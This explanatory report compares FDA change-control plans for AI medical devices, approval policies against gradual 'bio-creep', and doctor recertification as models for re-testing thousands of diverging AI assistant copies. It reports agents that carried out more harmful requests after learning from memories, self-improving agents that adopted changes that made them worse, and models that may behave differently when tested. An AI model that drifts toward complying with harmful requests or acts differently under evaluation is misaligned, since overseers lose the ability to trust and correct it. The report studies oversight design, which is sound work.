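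Limiting what updates may change can let a manufacturer test in advance for every permitted update. For example, software might give each chest X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for a collapsed lung and alert a doctor when the score is above 0.5. Automatic updates may move this threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, but may not change the model's weights. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of alerts, so sensitivity is lowest at 0.6 and specificity is lowest at 0.4. If the manufacturer tests those two settings before release and finds sensitivity and specificity good enough at both, they will be good enough at every setting in between, at least for patients like those in the test.

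There is no such shortcut if the software retrains its weights, because different patients' scores can then move in different directions. Someone has to test each new version, and the test is difficult to automate because calculating sensitivity requires knowing which patients really had a collapsed lung, which often only clinicians can tell. Software that updated itself every night would need newly labelled cases every night or have to reuse old ones. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test cases how they will stop developers from learning too much about those cases. It also asks whether there will be a plan for returning devices to a previous version, if applicable.

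Cursor's updates to Composer are fairly close to what a plan for automatic updates might permit, except that no regulator has to agree to Cursor's tests or pass marks in advance.

### One algorithm at 50 hospitals

The guidance also distinguishes global changes, which are the same on every device, from local adaptations, which differ between devices to suit a particular hospital or patient. A plan that includes local adaptations should describe the local conditions that justify them. The labelling should also describe changes specific to the user's site.

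The ventilator example comes closest to this. The manufacturer retrains the software for patients with a particular disorder, checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and installs the new version only at the sites where it applies. The label explains how the model accounts for local experience and the prevalence of the disorder. The manufacturer still does all this manually, and the example doesn't include the number of patients needed at each site.

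That number can be very large. Suppose 50 hospitals install the X-ray software and the manufacturer retrains each copy on the hospital's own images. Before release, the software found 92% of collapsed lungs, and the plan requires at least 90%. Under the guidance, the manufacturer has to test all 50 versions. The FDA asks how the manufacturer will determine the number of patients, but doesn't prescribe one.

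If one of the hospitals sees 100 collapsed lungs a year and its version finds 92 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 97%, so a year of cases can't show that the version meets the 90% minimum. If the version keeps finding 92%, the manufacturer needs about 700 cases, or seven years at this hospital, before the whole interval is above 90%. For all 50 hospitals, the manufacturer needs about 35,000 cases, and it can't also use any of them for training.

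The manufacturer could instead pool the hospitals' results, which cover 5,000 cases a year, enough to measure the average to within one percentage point. But the average would also be 92% if 45 of the versions found 93% of collapsed lungs and the other five found only 83%. Even testing one of those five separately might be inconclusive, because finding 83 out of 100 gives an interval from about 76% to just over 90%. A stricter rule would catch more of the bad versions but would also wrongly flag some of the good ones.

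Choosing test patients is also difficult. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. This is sensible for a model meant for everyone, because it shows that the model hasn't merely learned patterns specific to one hospital. But if a version is retrained for one hospital, patients from elsewhere can't show whether the retraining has achieved its purpose. The manufacturer has to divide that hospital's own cases between training and testing, and a small hospital has few cases to divide.

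A reasonable compromise would be to test each local version twice, first on a large set of cases shared by all 50 hospitals, to check whether retraining had damaged the model in general, and then on the hospital's own cases, to check whether retraining had helped there. If the local version didn't clearly perform better than the original on local cases, the hospital could keep the original. Many small hospitals would probably do so, which suggests that local adaptation is easiest to justify where there are many patients or where the original performs badly.

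### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used the scheme so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 28% of the plans, the researchers couldn't find all four of the elements they looked for, such as an impact assessment or a way of notifying users. The FDA sees the whole plan, so the gaps may be only in what manufacturers make public. Even so, some hospitals can't easily find out how their software may change.

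It is unclear whether any of the 43 devices learns automatically or adapts locally in use, because Eglovitch does not break them down this way. There is therefore little public evidence that anyone has tried the two provisions that matter most for diverging copies.

Dabek and colleagues regard the low uptake as a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and suspect there are barriers nobody has identified. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, which deals with European law, suggests one. A plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and makers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee theirs. This restriction is reasonable, because the FDA authorises the changes before they exist and has to be satisfied that the device will remain safe and effective with each of them. But much of the appeal of continual learning is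 that a system can learn things its maker didn't anticipate, and a plan can't cover those changes.

In 2023, the British and Canadian regulators joined the FDA in publishing guiding principles for change control plans. Japan has had a comparable scheme, IDATEN, since 2020, in which a manufacturer gets its plan confirmed in advance and then only has to notify the regulator of each change. The EU's AI Act also makes an exception for changes fixed in advance. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes stricter rules in China, under which a device may not learn while in use, and retraining requires a new submission if it makes a statistically significant difference to performance.

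### What a general-purpose assistant lacks

The FDA's method suits the cancer-imaging software because the software has one narrow task. Doctors can find out whether a highlighted spot was cancer, so the manufacturer can count the errors. The manufacturer also knows roughly what future inputs will look like, since they will be the same kind of image from the same kind of patient.

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to fit into this scheme, as the FDA recognises. In *FDA Perspective*, a November 2025 presentation on mental-health devices that use generative AI, Guerrieri (2025) asked how specific planned changes can be "given the nature of the technology", and what boundaries automatic updates would need. In an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency explained that evaluators have traditionally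 tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but that the range may be too large for this to be practical with generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

The paper shows which alternatives the agency is considering but sets no policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that its 26 questions cover AI agents and competency-based evaluation before release. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That would make checks on devices already in use more important, but as the 50 hospitals show, those checks may reveal little about any one copy.

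In a change control plan for the 10,000 workplace assistants, the developer could describe one local adaptation quite precisely: the copy at the security firm may write programs that test passwords, because the firm's clients have given permission. Setting a pass mark would be harder, since it may be impossible to establish afterwards whether a particular request was legitimate. The notes that make this copy more likely to help with passwords might also change how it handles the firm's payroll, which the plan doesn't cover and the protocol doesn't test.

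A developer could still use part of the method by setting a limit on one measurable behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests that an agent carries out. If the limit had been 25% in Zhao and colleagues' household test, their GPT-4o agent would have passed before it learned from harmless chores and failed afterwards, and the developer could then have withheld the new memories. But this limit would cover only one kind of behaviour in one setting, whereas sensitivity and specificity cover most of what the cancer-imaging software does.

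## Approving many small updates: the problem of gradual decline

Under a change control plan, a manufacturer can release dozens of updates that no regulator reviews. Each may pass its test, yet the software may end up much worse than the version the regulator authorised. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, studied how this happens and which approval rules prevent it. They call the gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials.

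### Non-inferiority trials and their margin

When an effective drug already exists, giving some patients a placebo may be unethical. A company can instead run a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that its new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Such a drug may still be worth having if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects.

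The company has to show that the loss is smaller than the margin, say 5 percentage points. If the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 1 to 4 points, the drug passes, even though it is almost certainly a little worse. A drug whose interval runs from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 8 fails, even though the trial found no clear difference.

*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* sets out two principles for choosing the margin. The new drug should keep part of the old one's benefit, typically at least half, and the loss should be small enough for doctors to accept. The margin is the narrower of these two limits. Companies may still set wide margins, because narrow ones require very large trials.

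Bio-creep starts when a slightly inferior drug passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the comparison drug for the next generation of trials, as Beryl and Vach (2011) describe in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* If drug B is tested only against drug A, and drug C only against drug B, nobody has compared C with A. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin (how much worse a new drug can be and still pass) at least partly on A's original trials against a placebo.

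### Ten approvals and a loss of eight points

Suppose diagnostic software gives the right answer in 90% of cases, and every update lowers that figure by 0.8 points. If the manufacturer compares each update with its predecessor and allows a margin of 1 point, every update can pass. Accuracy falls to 89.2% after the first update, 88.4% after the second, and 82% after the tenth.

Each of these approvals is correct, since each update is within a point of the version before it. A larger test would only confirm this.

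If the manufacturer compares each update with the original instead, the first update still passes. The second is 1.6 points below the original, which is outside the margin, so a good test will usually reject it. The software stays at 89.2% until somebody proposes something better.

But comparing only with the original also has a weakness. If earlier updates had raised accuracy to 95%, an update that lowered it to 89.5% would still be acceptable, although users would lose 5.5 points at once. This is a good reason for the FDA's advice to compare with both the original and the previous version.

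### How repeated testing lets bad updates through

Bio-creep can happen even when every test result is correct, but the risk of a wrong result also grows with each update tested. Suppose a developer submits 20 unacceptable updates, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing because the test cases happen to favour it. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. For *G* independent updates that each pass with probability *η*, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *η*)^*G*, which approaches 1 as *G* grows, as Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*.

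If 10,000 copies each submit one such update, about 500 pass. To reduce the chance of approving even one bad update to 5%, the operator would need a test that passes only one bad update in 200,000. Each test would need about four and a half times as many cases to keep the same 80% chance of passing a good update.

The rule for approving an update also matters. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an update whose performance fell by more than the allowed margin on one of 32 groups of test cases. A rule that releases an update unless it detects harm released this one in 99.7% of trials. A non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any loss is within the margin, released it in 2.6%. Cursor's rule for Composer releases a checkpoint if nothing has become significantly worse. That sounds like the weaker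 kind of rule, though Cursor has so much user data that it may be able to detect quite small losses.

When Zhang and Wu's team tried the stricter rule on small networks that recognize handwritten digits, it rejected every update, including some that had raised average accuracy. There were only 35 to 37 test cases per digit, too few to prove any update safe.

### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues assume that a manufacturer may propose any update, including harmful ones. They measure software by its sensitivity and specificity. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than the margin and at least one improves.

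The paper compares six policies. Blind approves every update and Fixed approves none. Reset compares each update with the latest approved version, and Baseline compares it with the original. The other two are named after the error rates they control.

The Bad Approval Count (BAC) is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window of time. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, so the count includes both bio-creep and lucky passes. The BAC policy keeps it below a limit in this way:

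1. The manufacturer proposes an update, and the policy waits for new patient data, which the update can't have learned from.
2. It compares the update with every version approved so far, from the oldest to the newest, and stops at the first failure. A bad update has to get past the first version it is unacceptable against, so the extra comparisons don't make a wrong approval more likely.
3. Each proposal uses up part of an error allowance. With an allowance of 0.2 spread evenly over 15 proposals, each could have about a 1.3% chance of a wrong approval.
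4. The policy gets that part of the allowance back once the proposal has dropped out of the window. With an endless window it would never get anything back, and later updates would have little chance of approval, however good they were.

The Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios (BABR) allow more errors when software keeps improving. A benchmark is an approved version that has tested better than the previous benchmark. The bad approval ratio is the number of bad approvals in the window divided by one plus the number of new benchmarks. The bad benchmark ratio uses the same formula but replaces bad approvals with benchmarks that weren't really better. Dividing by the number of approvals would make cheating easier, because a manufacturer could add approvals by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other. Each new benchmark also increases the error allowance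 under the BABR policy.

### What happened in the simulations

The margin was 5 points for both measures. In one simulation, the manufacturer tried to cause bio-creep with updates that each lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The updates alternated which measure they lowered, so every pair reduced both by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better every ten rounds. The table shows results averaged over 50 runs, from *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), the preprint of the study.

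| Policy | What an update must be acceptable against | Final sensitivity when updates slowly got worse | Final sensitivity when updates rose and fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | All approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% |
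| BABR | All approved versions | 77.7% | 79.9% |

When updates slowly got worse, Reset approved about nine of them and lost more than 7 points of sensitivity, while BAC approved about one. Baseline did as well as BAC in this case. It did badly when the quality of updates rose and fell, because the original software was so weak that almost any update was acceptable by comparison. Baseline approved about 42 updates in that case, and the quality of the approved software fell as well as rose.

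Reset did slightly better than BAC and BABR in that second simulation. Feng and colleagues attribute this to Reset's less strict test for approving updates.

Cautious approval policies can also delay good updates. In a simulation where the manufacturer retrained its model on more and more data, every policy except Fixed ended with a sensitivity of about 95%. But averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 82.5% under BAC and 92.2% under Blind, because BAC took longer to approve the better versions.

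All the guarantees assume a constant population and data source. Feng and colleagues also simulated a population that changed so much that the ranking of two versions kept reversing. BAC then averaged about 69% on both measures, compared with 71% for leaving the original alone. They advise checking that the ranking of versions is fairly stable before using either controlled policy.

### Changing patients and reused test cases

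In practice patients do change, so a locked model can get worse without any updates. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed a method that learns how readily to approve updates. It runs several approval policies side by side, from cautious to permissive, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. The software may also decline to answer, for instance by passing a patient to a doctor, which counts as a fixed loss. If the population changes only a limited amount at a time, the average loss stays below that fixed loss plus a margin.

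Feng tested the method on ten years of intensive-care records and on Yelp reviews, where the task was to predict the star rating from the text. A locked model's average error on the reviews rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over the decade. The method did almost as well as the best policy tried on that data. But it needs correct answers for a representative sample of cases in every period, and it controls only one score.

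Feng then worked with FDA scientists on a project, *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, which covered both changing data and the reuse of test cases. On changing data, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) studied how to adjust a hospital's risk predictions as new data come in without overcorrecting (*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*).

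New test cases are expensive, so developers may want to reuse old ones, but every approval or rejection reveals a little about them. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who submitted 50 updates to the same 100 test cases and exploited what each decision revealed. All the updates were worse than the original model, yet an uncorrected test approved at least one of them 75% of the time. By the end, the test indicated that the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

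The corrected methods limited the chance of approving any bad update to 10%. The developer learns only whether each update passed, and the methods divide the 10% among all the sequences of answers the developer might receive. With 15 updates there are 32,767 possible tests, so a simple correction is very strict. In a simulation with mostly good updates, it approved an average of two of the 15. A better method, which accounted for how similar the updates were to a plan fixed in advance, approved an average of 5.5.

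### Agents that approve their own updates

Researchers have since found the same problem in AI agents that rewrite their own instructions. A common rule is to keep any change that raises the score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small Qwen2.5 models, using 40 test problems, when no real improvement was available. The agents adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% didn't help. The weakest model lost 4.9 points.

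Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, used a non-inferiority test with a single error allowance for the whole run. The share of adopted changes that made the agent worse fell from 46% to 3%, and the agents still improved by about 25 points. But the test compares each change with the latest version, so a series of losses, each small enough to pass, could still add up. In practice the agents lost very little performance, though nobody was trying to make them decline gradually.

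Sun, Zeng and Wang avoid gradual decline by holding every version to the same fixed limit on errors. Their agents analyse data, for example to decide whether one drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as another. Before each update is released, a validator runs it on newly simulated studies in which the products are not equivalent, and counts how often it wrongly approves them. The validator's allowed chance of passing a version that breaks the limit shrinks with each proposal, in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. These allowances have a finite sum, so the chance of ever releasing such a version stays below 0.5%, however many updates follow.

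The target was at most 5% wrong approvals. Validation kept every version at or below 4.5%, compared with a rate that reached 9.8% without it. A rule that adopted every update that made the agent better at recognising equivalent products exceeded 5% in all 20 runs. The method requires simulated studies whose right answer is known, and the agent's memory must stay frozen while a version is in use.

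### Ten thousand separate series of updates

Comparison with the original has a practical advantage for the 10,000 workplace assistants because they all started from the same audited snapshot. A developer can run a shared set of test cases once on the snapshot and then on each copy after its updates. Any copy that is truly within the margin is still close to the snapshot's evaluation result. If each copy is compared only with its own previous version, some could be at 82% while others are still at 90%, and every copy would have passed all its checks.

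The error allowance is harder to carry over to many copies. For a single product, a BAC limit of 0.2 allows at most one expected bad approval every five windows. Applied separately to 10,000 copies, the same limit allows up to 2,000 expected bad approvals per window. To keep the expected total to one per window, the developer would have to cut each copy's allowance to 0.0001, and good updates would then rarely pass without far more test data.

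Testing updates also takes a lot of labelled data. One of the simulations used 200 new labelled cases per round. If each of 10,000 copies needed its own cases, a single round would take 2 million. Sharing cases between copies would reduce that number but, as with the 50 hospitals, shared cases can't test local work. The requests also change, since users ask different things of a copy that has become more obliging. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) corrects for how an agent's changes alter the conditions in which it is judged, but does not prove that the combined method is safe.

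The developer also has to decide what counts as an update. An assistant that writes a note after every conversation changes many times a day, too often to be tested each time under any policy described here. The developer could store new notes without using them, test them together once a week, and then add all or none of them. The copies would learn more slowly, but the developer would have a definite version to approve.

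An agent might do some of this testing itself. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes one that proposes changes to itself at night and keeps only those its tests clearly support. On most nights it kept none. From the second night on, even its comparisons on short tasks used at least 64 tasks per version.

### When safety has no agreed score

A non-inferiority test needs a score and a margin. Some safety properties can be scored, such as the share of harmful requests an assistant refuses and the share of harmless ones it completes. These two shares behave like sensitivity and specificity, so the same creep can affect them, with each update trading some of one for a little of the other.

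It is much less clear how to score honesty or the tendency to behave differently when tested. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* also points out that a non-inferiority trial requires a well-established standard for comparison. If nobody knows how honest the original assistant was, we learn little about a copy's honesty by showing that it is no worse than the original.

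An insensitive test makes this problem worse because it favours approval. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial unable to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one may still find a new drug non-inferior, since both appear to do equally well. Similarly, if the harmful requests in a safety test are so blatant that every version refuses them all, every update passes. The developer could check the test by including a version with its safety training removed, and if that version also passes, the test is useless for detecting a decline in safety.

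Developers can also check an update without scoring the model. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes that they declare, before training, the region of inputs where the update may change the model's decisions, and then measure how often decisions change outside that region. This measurement doesn't require knowing which decisions are correct. For the copy at the security firm, the region could be requests to test passwords. If the copy and the snapshot made the same decision on each of 3,000 randomly chosen requests of other kinds, the developer could be 95% confident that they differ on fewer than about 0.1% of such requests.

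Comparing each update with the snapshot would also stop small changes from adding up unnoticed. But somebody has to judge whether two differently worded answers amount to the same decision, and the method counts improvements as changes too. The comparison also doesn't show that the snapshot was safe.

Feng and colleagues doubt that a fully automated policy can both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that human experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automated policy in between. For the assistants, that analysis would also be the time to choose a new reference version. An improved copy could replace the old snapshot as the standard for later updates, but only after people had examined it as thoroughly as the original.

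## Doctors: licensing once, recertifying later

Doctors take similar exams at the start of their careers and then learn from different patients for decades. Medical regulators and certifying boards have had to decide how long a pass stays valid, and researchers have followed thousands of doctors to find out how well it predicts their later performance.

### Licence, certificate and recertification

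A licence is legal permission to practise medicine. In the United States and Canada, a state board or provincial college grants it after a doctor passes national examinations. Doctors don't have to sit those examinations again to keep it.

Board certification is an additional credential for a specialty. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), an independent nonprofit, issues it to internists, who treat adults without surgery, and to related specialists such as cardiologists. All its certificates originally lasted for life. It offered voluntary recertification from 1969, but fewer than 10% of eligible doctors took part, according to *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*. In 1990 the board began issuing certificates that doctors had to renew every ten years, but older certificates still never lapse.

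ABIM's *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment* describes a continuous assessment that doctors with newer certificates can now choose instead of a long examination every ten years. The board sends 30 multiple-choice questions each quarter. Doctors have five minutes for each question, may consult anything except another person, and usually see the correct answer straight away. Over five years they must open at least 500 of the 600 questions. The board then decides whether they have passed, and those who fail have a year to pass the long examination.

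According to ABIM, 99.0% of the 94,672 certificates due for assessment in 2025 met the requirement, 90% of them through the quarterly questions. This doesn't yet show that 99% of the holders know enough, because the quarterly assessment began in 2022 in most specialties and nobody had reached the decision at the end of its five years. Until that decision, doctors could drop out only by leaving too many questions unopened. Of the 940 certificates that missed the requirement, 820 belonged to doctors who never attempted the long examination they needed to pass.

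In the United Kingdom, doctors have to revalidate the licence itself, usually every five years. The General Medical Council (GMC)'s *What is revalidation?* explains that doctors have an annual appraisal of their whole practice, and a senior doctor called a responsible officer then tells the GMC whether they are up to date and giving good care. The GMC decides whether they keep the licence. Most doctors sit no examination; only those without a responsible officer or an approved substitute have to sit an assessment every five years. For general practitioners, the appraisal covers complaints and serious incidents every year, and feedback from patients and colleagues at least once per cycle, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). The British system therefore mainly reviews a doctor's work, unlike the American boards, which mainly test knowledge.

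### What the first examination predicts

*Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. Candidates dealt with 20 cases acted out by trained people. In three or four of these cases, examiners also scored how well the candidate communicated, for instance when counselling an adolescent about birth control. The study then counted the complaints that regulators judged valid during the doctors' first 2 to 12 years of practice.

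Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 valid complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 in the top quarter. After adjustment for sex, specialty, province and country of training, the bottom quarter's rate was 52% higher (95% confidence interval 30% to 78%). The scores for taking a history, examining patients and solving problems did not predict complaints.

A written examination also helped predict complaints, mainly through its questions on clinical decisions. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest these questions may have been predictive because their designers chose problems where doctors tend to make mistakes that affect patients. Designers of AI evaluations could choose test cases in the same way.

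These differences between groups are little help in predicting how any one doctor will do. At the rates above, a doctor in the bottom quarter would average 0.43 valid complaints in ten years and one in the top quarter 0.25, so the typical doctor in either group would have none. Three or four cases are too few to measure communication reliably, which probably made the link look weaker than it is. Because the study combines early and late years of practice, it can't show how quickly a score loses its predictive value.

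A smaller study from Alberta, *Do Canadian Medical Licensing Exam Scores Correlate with Physicians’ Future Performance* (2024), found that the odds of a complaint were 0.6% higher for each point lower a doctor scored on the first licensing examination, where the standard deviation is 100 points. Scores on the clinical skills examination did not predict complaints. Only 38 of the 539 family doctors had a complaint that the regulator had not dismissed, so the estimates are rough. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), which covers nearly 7,000 doctors and half a million hospital stays, found that new doctors with higher certification scores had fewer hospital patients who died or were readmitted.

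An examination can predict for years which doctors will do better than others, even if every doctor gets worse. But the 10,000 workplace assistants all started from one snapshot, so they have the same score, and it can't show which of them will later cause trouble.

### How doctors change with years in practice

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 sets of results relating doctors' years in practice or age to their knowledge or quality of care. In 32 of them (52%), the more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some. Thirteen found no link, two found that performance rose and then fell, and only two found that experience helped. All 12 studies of knowledge found a decline.

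The effect on patients is less certain. The review's strongest study of patient outcomes covered 39,007 heart attack patients and 4,546 doctors. Mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had graduated, but the standard error was 0.27%, so the true effect could be close to zero. Choudhry and colleagues counted studies by the direction of their results instead of estimating an average effect, because the studies had used too many different measures.

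The review can't separate doctors who had forgotten what they learned from doctors whose knowledge had gone out of date. In one survey, doctors under 40 were more likely to know which heart attack treatments save lives, and less likely to believe in one that trials had discredited. The older doctors may have remembered their training perfectly. An AI system with frozen weights could also fail a new test because its knowledge is out of date, so a worse result doesn't always mean the system has drifted.

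Studies that test the same people twice show divergence better. In *Medical knowledge decline*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared how 3,139 physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients alongside doctors, did on their first examination in 2013 and on another about six years later. They divided the questions by organ system and classed each system by how often people in a given specialty use knowledge of it. Someone who works in neurosurgery, for example, uses knowledge of the nervous system constantly and psychiatry rarely.

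Doctors who had passed the same examination became good at different subjects. Those who scored in the top 60% in a subject counted as proficient in it. Among doctors who were proficient at first, about 23% had lost that status six years later in the subject they used most, compared with about 41% in the subjects they used least. Doctors who started below the cutoff were also more likely to rise above it in their main subject.

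Because 60% counted as proficient each time, the method shows who gained or lost ground relative to the others, but not whether knowledge fell overall. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which recertifying doctors had a higher average score than first-time candidates but a lower pass rate, with the same pass mark. That can happen if most doctors improve while a minority fall well behind.

The results in little-used subjects suggest testing each assistant on skills it rarely needs as well as on its daily work. The copy in the billing office might get better at handling invoices while getting worse at recognising requests it should refuse.

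### Whether recertification improves care

A decline in knowledge is a reason to test doctors again, but it doesn't show that testing makes them better. The 1990 rule allowed a fairly direct comparison. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2014) compared 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to recertify in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who did not. The study looked at hospital admissions that better outpatient care might have prevented among older Medicare patients.

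From 1999–2000 to 2002–2005, these admissions rose from 37.9 to 61.8 per 1,000 patients a year in the first group and from 37.0 to 61.4 in the second. After adjustment, the two increases differed by 0.1 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.9), so an effect of more than about 3% in either direction is unlikely. Annual costs per patient grew by $167 less in the group that had to recertify, a difference equal to 2.5% of the average cost. In the interview *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014), the researchers said that the results neither supported nor ruled out an effect on quality, and that other measures might be more sensitive to recertification.

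*Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification* (Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) used ten such measures, including blood pressure control and cancer screening, to compare 71 internists whose certificates expired with 34 whose certificates lasted for life. The study covered four hospitals for military veterans and found no significant difference on any measure. But the group of 34 was small, and some of the estimates are imprecise. For aspirin after a heart attack, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.58 to 1.68. The hospitals also monitored everyone's performance continuously, which may have provided some of the benefit that recertification was meant to provide.

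Both studies concern the older system. For the quarterly questions, the largest result on deaths comes from ABIM (2025), which covers more than 4,000 hospital doctors and 260,000 hospital stays. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays. This suggests that the questions can identify doctors whose patients do worse. However, the deaths occurred in the two years before the doctors began the assessment, so the result can't show that answering the questions improved anyone's care.

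There is some evidence that doctors learn from the process. ABMS's *Board Certified Physicians Say Assessments Support Learning* describes a 2025 study in which family doctors who took a continuous assessment scored an average of 39 points more than a model had predicted from earlier data. But doctors who were predicted to fail tended to score even lower than predicted. Frequent questions with feedback may therefore help most doctors but not those who need help most. In a survey of ABIM's participants, 73% said the questions had led them to change patient care or plan to, although a survey can't confirm that care improved.

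Rottman, Caddick and colleagues (2023) report in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* that all 24 boards of the American Board of Medical Specialties were switching from a test every 6 to 10 years to more frequent assessment. By August 2026, more than 92,000 doctors were taking the American Board of Internal Medicine's quarterly assessment.

### The argument over cost and evidence

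Many doctors resent these requirements. *Medical specialty certification in the United States* reports that the cost of taking part in general medicine's programme rose from $795 in 2000 to $1,940 in 2014. It also cites an estimate that an internist's total costs over ten years averaged $23,607, most of which is the value of the doctor's own time. That estimate is very uncertain, ranging from about $5,000 to $66,000. Nearly 23,000 doctors signed a petition against changes to the programme. Doctors cannot easily refuse to take part, because many hospitals require a current certificate.

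Critics of recertification mainly object to the lack of evidence for it. Hudes (2026), in *MOC patient outcomes*, argues that medicine tracks results for drugs, devices and procedures but has never held recertification to the same standard. KevinMD's *Did ABIM MOC reform actually fix the problem for physicians* (2026) adds that the older studies never isolated the effect of recertification, and that there is no proof that answering quarterly questions leads to fewer readmissions or complications. Teirstein, writing for a rival certifying board, took the results of Hayes and colleagues as evidence that recertification has no effect on quality, but their study of 105 doctors is too small to support that conclusion.

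The boards reply that doctors' knowledge affects how their patients fare. ABIM's *News and Notes* from August 2026 cites an independent review of 44 studies, covering more than a million doctors, which linked better examination results to lower mortality, better prescribing and fewer complaints. It also cites research on 7,089 internists that looked at 25 tests and treatments of little value. Among patients of the top-scoring quarter of internists, 28.6% received at least one of them, compared with 31% among patients of the bottom quarter.

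This reply is good evidence that examinations measure something useful, but it doesn't show whether the requirement improves care, which is what the critics want to know. Gray and colleagues came closest to testing that, and found a small saving and no change in avoidable admissions. An operator of AI copies needs less from a re-test. The test only has to find a failing copy soon enough, because the operator can replace that copy instead of relying on it to improve.

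### How often to re-test 10,000 copies

A simple calculation illustrates what "soon enough" involves. It uses invented numbers because none of the experiments on agents measured how often deployed copies become unsafe.

Suppose a share *h* of the copies becomes unsafe each month. The operator tests every copy every *T* months, and each test catches an unsafe copy with probability *s*. The operator replaces every copy it catches with a safe one.

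A copy that becomes unsafe at a random time has to wait *T*/2 months on average for its next test. It takes 1/*s* tests on average to catch it, so after the first test there are another 1/*s* − 1 intervals of *T* months. Adding these up, the copy stays in use for *T* × (1/*s* − 1/2) months after becoming unsafe. Multiplying by *h* gives the share of copies that are unsafe at a given time:

unsafe share ≈ *h* × *T* × (1/*s* − 1/2)

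If *h* is 0.5% and *s* is 0.8, the results for 10,000 copies are:

| Time between tests | Unsafe copies at a given time | Tests per year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | About 225 | 20,000 |
| One month | About 38 | 120,000 |
| One week | About 9 | 520,000 |

Testing every month instead of every six months removes about 187 unsafe copies and requires 100,000 extra tests a year. Moving to weekly tests removes only 29 more and requires another 400,000 tests a year. Testing only some of the copies would require fewer tests, but any unsafe copy outside the sample would stay in use.

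A better test also helps, but copies can still go wrong between tests. With six months between tests, a perfect test would leave about 150 unsafe copies, and one that caught only 40% would leave about 600. With ten years between tests, as boards used to allow doctors, the formula is no longer accurate, but a fuller calculation puts about a third of the copies in the unsafe group. Even pilots, who are checked much more often than doctors, change far more slowly than these copies might.

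The time between decisions is what counts, and it can be much longer than the time between questions. ABIM collects answers every quarter but decides only after five years. A doctor whose knowledge fell below the standard in the first year could keep the certificate for the rest of the cycle and the extra year after it. Similarly, an operator who collected test results monthly but acted on them only once a year would gain little from the monthly tests.

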